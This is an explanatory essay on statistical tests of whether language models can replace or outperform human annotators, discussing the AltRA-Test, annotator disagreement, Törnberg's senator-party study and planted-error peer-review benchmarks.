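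The ordinary test is meant for tasks where no correct answers are available, and the paper offers no way to show that a model outperforms people on those tasks. For researchers who have labels from a single expert, it offers a variant that compares how closely the model and newly recruited non-experts match that expert. A pass would show that the model is a better substitute for this expert than the recruits are, or close enough given the allowance, but the result would be uncertain because it uses one person's labels as the standard.

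### Replacing one label in the panel

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label many of the same items. Crowd workers often label only a few items, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test for these cases. Of the 20 datasets they collected, 11 did not meet the requirements of the Alternative Annotator Test.

They draw a random sample of items, choose three human labels for each, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha. Then they replace one of the three labels on every item with the model's label and calculate alpha again. They repeat this hundreds of times with new samples. The allowance is a tenth of the disagreement among the people:

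allowance = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

Replacing the labels is allowed to lower human alpha by up to 0.04 if it starts at 0.60, and by up to 0.01 if it starts at 0.90. The model passes if the drop stays within the limit in at least about 95% of the samples.

Three people's labels for an item form three pairs, and replacing one label with the model's changes two of them. Suppose again that there are two possible labels, now equally common, and that each person is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two people then disagree on 18% of items. With the allowance, average disagreement across the three pairs can rise to 19.8%. The pair without the model stays at 18%, so the model may disagree with people up to 20.7% of the time, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. This table gives the lowest accuracy that can pass each test when the number of items is very large.

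| | Experts right on 90% | Crowd workers right on 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Annotator Test, recommended allowance | 65% | 55% |
| AltRA-Test | 87% | 64% |

The newer test is much stricter when the people are accurate. In Omar and colleagues' main simulations, which used 200 items, it passed 98% of the models that made fewer errors than the people and about 1% of those that made more.

They then tested 18 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026, on text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle all four, which left 201 pairs of model and dataset. Models passed in 71 pairs (35%) when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. The second figure is more generous because each model had up to five attempts.

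Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 8 of 17. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on hate speech or on rating how lonely a writer was. People's loneliness ratings had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one rating in three with a model's lowered it to 0.69 at best.

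Including the model's label in the panel raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes. Omar and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is a better choice than another person from the same pool. This is reasonable if the aim is to identify the annotators' shared judgments, but a model can also raise agreement by repeating their shared mistakes.

The two tests sometimes disagree. Omar and colleagues could apply both to nine datasets, with an allowance of 0.1 for the older test. The results matched in 68 of 94 cases, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.44. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed the AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. A study that reports a pass should at least name the test and the allowance.

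Neither test is informative when people barely agree. In simulations, a program that chose labels at random never passed the AltRA-Test when human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. If people's labels are close to random, another random label is hard to distinguish from theirs. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their datasets fall below that level, so a pass on any of them is weak evidence for the model.

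### The ideal model repeats the majority

Calderon and colleagues prove that under their scoring rule for labels, a model that always gives the majority label gets a perfect score. The rule compares the model with one person at a time, by how well each matches the other annotators. If the person also gave the majority label, the two tie, which counts in the model's favour. If the person gave another label, the majority label was at least as common as that one, and it is more common once the person is left out, so the model matches the remaining annotators better. For numerical ratings, the ideal model gives the average rating.

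The model lost to all three people on tweet 5 because it caught the sarcasm and they missed it. If the majority was right about the other four tweets, the model was right on all five and each person on only three, yet they come out as equals in the test. If the model had missed the sarcasm too, its p(model) would have risen from 0.8 to 1. If only one of the people had caught it, the model would have beaten that person by missing it, but only tied with everyone by catching it.

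Shared mistakes can therefore make a worse model look better than a perfect one. Suppose all three people misread the same sarcastic tweets, which make up 10% of the total, and each labels 95% of the rest correctly, with independent mistakes on those.

| | Perfect model | Model that also misreads sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| Fits better than the person left out | 4% of tweets | 4% of tweets |
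| Fits worse than the person left out | 10% of tweets | Almost none |
| Disagrees with a given person | 14.5% of tweets | 4.5% of tweets |

The people label 85.5% of the tweets correctly and disagree with each other on about 8.6%. The perfect model would fail the AltRA-Test because it would lower their agreement by far more than the allowance, while the model that misreads sarcasm would pass because it would raise their agreement.

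Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors a model shares with the annotators. They also simulated annotators who tended to make one particular mistake on each item. Among models that made fewer errors than these annotators, those with the same tendency passed every time, while those without it passed 91% of the time.

This matters less when people are nearly always right. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10H, consists of small pictures to sort into ten categories, such as cat or lorry. People matched a separate set of reference labels 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Passing was a good sign of accuracy on this dataset, but there were few pictures on which a model could be right when most people were wrong.

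Passing this kind of test is evidence that a model can replace one of the annotators, but not that it gives better answers than they do, because a model with better answers would often disagree with them.

### When people disagree for good reasons

When people label a joke as offensive or not, two of them can understand it equally well and still give different labels, unlike in the earlier examples, where disagreement meant that someone was wrong. Suppose 60% of people find a joke offensive. Two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that labels it "offensive" will agree with a random person 60% of the time. The model can therefore score eight points higher than people do without understanding the joke any better.

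For such tasks, whether a model is better than human annotators depends on what its labels are for. A website that removes whatever most of its users object to needs a model that predicts the majority view, but if the aim is to protect the people a joke targets, their opinion of it may matter more. Calderon and colleagues note that the person who recognises hate speech is often a single sensitive annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group. They suggest giving more weight to such annotators, or to items that even one person flagged. This changes whose judgement the model has to match, and no statistical test can show whether the change is right. Researchers should decide whose judgement to use before they see which model that decision favours.

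Passing a test against a whole panel is weak evidence that a model labels like the smaller groups within it. Omar and colleagues simulated a panel with a larger and a smaller group that held different views. A model that labelled like the larger group often passed, sometimes even when it made more errors than the annotators. A model that labelled like the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel, even if it followed the smaller group's views more reliably than that group's own members did.

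One proposal is to run the test separately within each group of raters. A trial of this used DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, and sorted the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when tested against the whole panel, but only Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna all failed with the Latinx raters, and Luna also failed in two other groups.

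These were narrow failures, and a model tested against 13 groups has 13 chances to fail by bad luck. The Latinx raters also agreed with each other more than any other group did (an alpha of 0.25), which made their allowance the smallest. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, as it was in eight of the groups. The results justify a closer look at how these models judge conversations that Latinx raters consider unsafe, but they don't establish that Gemma represents everyone.

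Sometimes researchers want to preserve the disagreement itself, for instance to study how divided people are about a joke. Replacing people with a model that always gives the majority view would make them look more united than they are. Omar and colleagues offer a version of their test that also fails a model for raising agreement too much, but it needs many more items. With 300 items, it passed only about half of the simulated models that were exactly as error-prone as the people. It also still uses one label per item from the model, which can't show that 60% of people would say one thing and 40% another.

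### How many people should label each item?

Three annotators are enough to run either test, but too few to show reliably what people in general think. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will call it inoffensive 35% of the time. With eleven annotators, this still happens 25% of the time.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how best to divide a fixed budget for labels between items and raters per item to compare two systems reliably. They simulated ratings based on real datasets, including ones about toxic comments and offensive language. On every dataset, at least one way of scoring the systems allowed a reliable comparison with no more than 1,000 labels in total. The design that needed the fewest labels almost always had more than ten raters per item.

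*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. But the best design depends on what researchers want to measure. Extra items help more than extra raters if they only want to know how often a system matches the majority, but they need more raters per item to learn how well it reflects the range of opinion. With 1,000 labels, they might collect three for each of 333 jokes in the first case and 20 for each of 50 jokes in the second.

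These calculations treated every rating as independent, although someone who is strict about one comment is probably strict about the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by resampling whole raters, not just single ratings. On a dataset where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, the number of labels needed to compare two systems on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The design that needed the fewest labels for accuracy still had one rater per comment, so "more than ten" raters isn't a general rule. On DICES-350, every measure that gave a reliable result needed at least 40 raters per conversation.

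Those figures come from an easy comparison, in which the researchers had randomly altered 30% of the worse system's answers. Real systems often differ by less, and telling them apart would take more labels. The studies also compare two systems rather than a model with people, so their numbers don't apply directly to replacement tests.

To test a model group by group, the AltRA-Test needs at least three labels per item from every group. Checking a model separately against the five racial groups in DICES-350 therefore requires at least 15 raters per conversation, while many datasets have only three to five raters per item.

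## Can models and people be scored against facts that no annotator decided?

A model can get credit for being right where every annotator is wrong only if the correct answer comes from another source. Some tasks have such a source. For example, public records show a senator's party, and someone who has hidden a mistake in a document knows where it is. On these tasks, a study can show that a model is more accurate than experts.

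### Guessing a senator's party

Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, used tweets that US senators had posted in the two months before the 2020 election. After removing replies, retweets, tweets with links and very short tweets, he randomly selected 250 by Democrats and 250 by Republicans. GPT-4, crowd workers and political scientists all received the same instructions to use their knowledge of US politics to guess the writer's party, even if the tweet didn't contain enough information.

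A pilot without strict quality checks produced crowd answers no better than chance. For the main run, Törnberg admitted only workers in the United States with Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification, mixed in questions with obvious answers, and collected ten answers per tweet. He also used the real answers to reject work that was no more accurate than chance, which raised the crowd's score slightly. The journal version, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, reports these results.

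| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 93.4% |
| Three experts, majority vote | 86.0% |
| Ten crowd workers, most common answer | 85.4% |
| Average expert | 83.0% |
| Average crowd worker | 80.4% |
| A program that only counts words | 79.2% |

GPT-4 got 33 of the 500 tweets wrong, and the experts' majority vote got 70 wrong. If that vote had been the answer key, at least 37 of GPT-4's correct answers would have counted as errors. One was for a tweet about Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten workers guessed that a Democrat had written it. GPT-4 correctly answered "Republican" and, when asked why, mentioned the party's opposition to abortion.

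Törnberg also measured bias, by comparing how often each group answered "Democrat" when the correct share was half. Every group gave that answer too often, GPT-4 and the experts to a similar degree and the crowd more so. The journal version relies partly on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two parties, and treats a high value as a sign that GPT-4 had no strong bias. But macro F1 barely changes with bias here. GPT-4's value would round to 0.934 whether its 33 mistakes were evenly split or were all Republicans mistaken for Democrats, which would have made it count 283 Democrats instead of 250. The share of "Democrat" answers would reveal such a bias, and the article reports that GPT-4 was only a few per cent away from an even split.

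### What does a correct guess show?

The experts had PhDs in political science or related fields, and the article presents them as a reasonable upper limit on what human coders can do. But the two experts in the 2023 version did not work on US politics, and a Washington reporter might have been more accurate. The article says that GPT-4 was more accurate than human coders in all 11 countries it covers. People labelled only the American tweets, so in the other ten countries GPT-4 was compared only with two trained programs, which it beat.

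GPT-4 may have seen the tweets before, since they were public under the senators' names more than two years before its release. If GPT-4 got every tweet with a clue right and guessed on the rest, its error rate of 6.6% means that about 13% of the tweets held no clue. According to the article, a significant share of the messages were nearly impossible to guess, such as birthday wishes to staff. If that share was well above 13%, GPT-4 either used clues that a reader would miss or recognised some of the tweets. Such clues exist, since the word-counting program did nearly as well as the average crowd worker after training on 10,000 other tweets from the two parties. Törnberg also ran a similar analysis on randomly chosen users, whose party isn't public, to check that GPT-4 did about as well on them.

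Guessing a writer's party differs from ordinary annotation, so even a perfect score would not show how well a model or person annotates. When one senator's tweet quoted a psalm about God's mercy, GPT-4 and nine of the ten workers correctly guessed "Republican". But the psalm isn't a partisan position, so an annotator whose codebook asked whether the tweet took one should answer no. Stereotypes about who quotes scripture can help an annotator guess a writer's party, but relying on such stereotypes in a task like labelling hostility would produce one-sided errors.

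### Errors hidden in medical papers

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint reporting a much larger gap. They gave 15 language models medical papers with deliberate errors in their methods, such as a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients to treatments. According to GeekWeek, a Polish technology site, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, while human reviewers had found 27%. The weakest model found just over half.

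The human reviewers took part in an experiment at the BMJ, a medical journal, about twenty years earlier. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. Their later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%. The 27% may be lower because it includes the minor errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes another trial, in which 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses and 16% found none. Human reviewers have therefore scored low on more than one set of papers.

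Schroter and colleagues put their test papers and descriptions of the errors on the BMJ's website, so both could have ended up in the models' training data. Rust's team therefore also tested the models on the same 14 types of error in 58 trials published in 2026. Most of these trials came out after the models' training ended, and the models had no internet access. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its success. But the human figure comes only from the old papers, whose answers may have leaked.

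The two sides also had different judges. Two researchers had counted the errors that the BMJ reviewers found. Gomenyuk (2026), in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, reports that in the new study two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, compared each review with a fixed answer key, with the reviewer's identity hidden. The fixed key left less room for judgment than an adjudicator has, but the models still had to classify vague remarks as finding an error or not. If the models scored more leniently than the two researchers, part of the gap comes from the judging. Opus 5 also has the same developer as the winning model. Scoring the old human reviews with the same two models would remove most of this doubt.

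### Were the reviewers trying to find every error?

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that the comparison was somewhat unfair because a language model keeps checking for errors after it has found some. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has enough to recommend rejection and may not write down a third. Schroter and colleagues had already raised this possibility. Their reviewers were unpaid, knew that the papers were part of a study, and received the journal's standard guidance rather than a request to list every error.

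Early stopping can't explain all the missed errors, though, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had not stopped after finding enough errors to reject the paper, yet they found fewer errors in general than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them reported the biased randomisation, compared with more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection.

Instructions make a large difference to models too. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, found 12.1% of the errors when the prompt asked for an ordinary review. Adding one sentence that told the models to verify the paper raised the share to 22.2%.

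If a similar sentence had doubled the human figure, the BMJ reviewers would have found 54% of the errors, still far fewer than Opus 5.5. Training would have helped less. On the second paper, reviewers who had studied a training package found 35% of the major errors, compared with 24% for those without training, and six months later there was no clear benefit. Using more than one reviewer, as journals usually do, would help more. Three reviewers who each found 27% of the errors independently would together find 1 − 0.73³, or 61%. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors.

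Opus 5.5 therefore very probably finds more errors of this kind than one BMJ reviewer, or even three. Nobody knows how large its lead would be over people paid to find every error.

### Errors found and errors invented

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a reviewer who reported all 14 kinds of error in every paper would find every planted one. GeekWeek reports that the models also found fault with unaltered papers in 14% to 29% of cases. The most common complaint was that a paper's conclusions went further than its results. Some of the complaints may have been justified, since published trials have flaws too.

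In a test where every paper contains the error, a model's tendency to raise false alarms doesn't lower its score, but in ordinary use false alarms can outnumber real discoveries. Suppose that an error occurs in 5 of every 100 papers, and that a model reports it in 96% of the papers that have it and 14% of those that don't. For every 100 papers, the model will report the error in about 18, and only about 5 of those will have it. If its false alarm rate is 29%, it will report the error in about 32 papers to find the same 5. A fair comparison would also measure the false alarm rate for people.

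*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many comments each system made. The table shows part of the result, with the last column calculated from the other two. Reviewer3 is a commercial reviewing tool.

| System | Planted errors found | Comments | Comments per planted error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
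| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

The systems that found the most errors also tended to make the most comments. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made 70 comments per paper, and an author would have to check them all. Litvak did not measure how many were correct, so the table can't show whether GPT-5.5 was better at identifying errors than Reviewer3 or only less selective.

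### Who decides which errors to plant?

Planted errors don't need to be labeled, but whoever invents them controls how hard the test is. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything. He replaced it with subtler errors, many of them made by deleting a sentence whose absence a careful reviewer would notice, such as the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure. All seven of the errors that no system found were deletions. The best score of 71 therefore reflects how hard he made the test. Comparing people with models on this set would also be unfair, because he made it harder based on where models had succeeded.

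Using models to write the errors could bias the results in the other direction, because a model asked to insert errors into a paper may choose the kinds that models are also likely to look for. Litvak developed his benchmark with Claude's help, and Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors include Shah, automatically built a set of 713 paper-error pairs.

Results vary widely even on one set of planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a system called Skepthical found 71% of 177 errors in astrophysics papers, and GPT-5.5 with structured instructions found 81% of 180 errors in machine-learning papers. Two open models tuned to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

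Errors that scientists made by accident are a better guide to ordinary use. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes 91 errors in 83 published papers. Each error was serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and the researchers checked them with the papers' authors. The best model they tested found about 21%. The models were older than Litvak's, so the difference between 21% and 71% doesn't show how much harder natural errors are. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used papers that their authors had withdrawn from a public archive. In both cases the people who wrote the text confirm the errors, but the tests include only errors that somebody had already noticed, so a model gets no credit for finding a real error that nobody has admitted.

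Finding errors is also only part of reviewing a paper. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tried to compare whole reviews, using reports written by well-paid experts. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that GPT-5.5 rated Claude Opus's review above the human one in every pair, and that three former journal editors, who read ten of the pairs, preferred it 87% of the time. Comparing whole reviews covers qualities that planted errors can't test, such as how well a reviewer judges the main idea. But it measures readers' preferences, and an editor may prefer a thorough review without discovering that some of its criticisms are false.

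### When the recorded fact is wrong

Records contain mistakes too. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a chemist, Sebastian Pios, whose model predicted boiling points that repeatedly differed from those in a reference database more than 75 years old. He assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original papers, he found that the errors were in the database. An answer key copied from the database would have had the same weakness as imperfect expert labels. However, Pios could check a doubtful value against its source, while the only source for a disputed stance label is someone's reading of a tweet.

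Models and people can also be scored against later events. Kellogg Insight describes research on using AI to predict whether a published finding will replicate, meaning that someone who repeats the study gets the same result. In 2015, researchers found that 60% of the psychology papers they tested failed to replicate. If a model and an expert make their predictions before anyone repeats the study, neither can have seen the answer, so this design avoids leaked labels better than any old dataset can. But a sound study can fail to replicate by bad luck and a careless one can succeed, so the outcome is a noisy guide to a paper's quality. If annotators were asked whether the methods were sound, scoring them on replication would test them on a different question.

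### From facts to concepts

Finding a planted error resembles ordinary annotation more than identifying a senator's party does, because spotting faults is part of a reviewer's job. Törnberg's comparison is fairer, though, because he gave people and GPT-4 the same tweets and instructions within weeks of each other. Rust's team compared 2026 models with volunteers who had received different instructions two decades earlier.

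Neither result is much evidence of whether a model can tell which comments are toxic or which articles are biased. GPT-4 beat the experts at guessing a party, but it fell slightly short of a second expert when He and colleagues had it label biomedical abstracts. Knowing a great deal about politics helps with guessing a party, but labeling the abstracts depends on applying one project's categories as its designers intended, which can't be tested against records of American politics.

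Some questions in a codebook have an answer that doesn't depend on annotators. For example, the person who wrote a comment knows whether "they" meant immigrants, and could say so. Whether the comment is toxic has no such answer. Its writer can explain what it was meant to do, but a remark meant as a joke can still hurt people. Planting examples doesn't provide an answer either. Someone who adds an insult to an ordinary comment knows which words are new, but readers still have to decide whether those words make the comment toxic.

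Researchers could replace a concept that requires judgment with a recorded fact, such as whether a moderator removed a comment or whether anyone reported it. But a moderator's decision is also an annotator's label, made under a website's rules and perhaps in a hurry, and reports depend on who saw the comment and who bothers to complain. Similarly, a study of political bias in articles could score annotators on whether they identify the author's party, but a Democrat can write a fair article about a Democrat.
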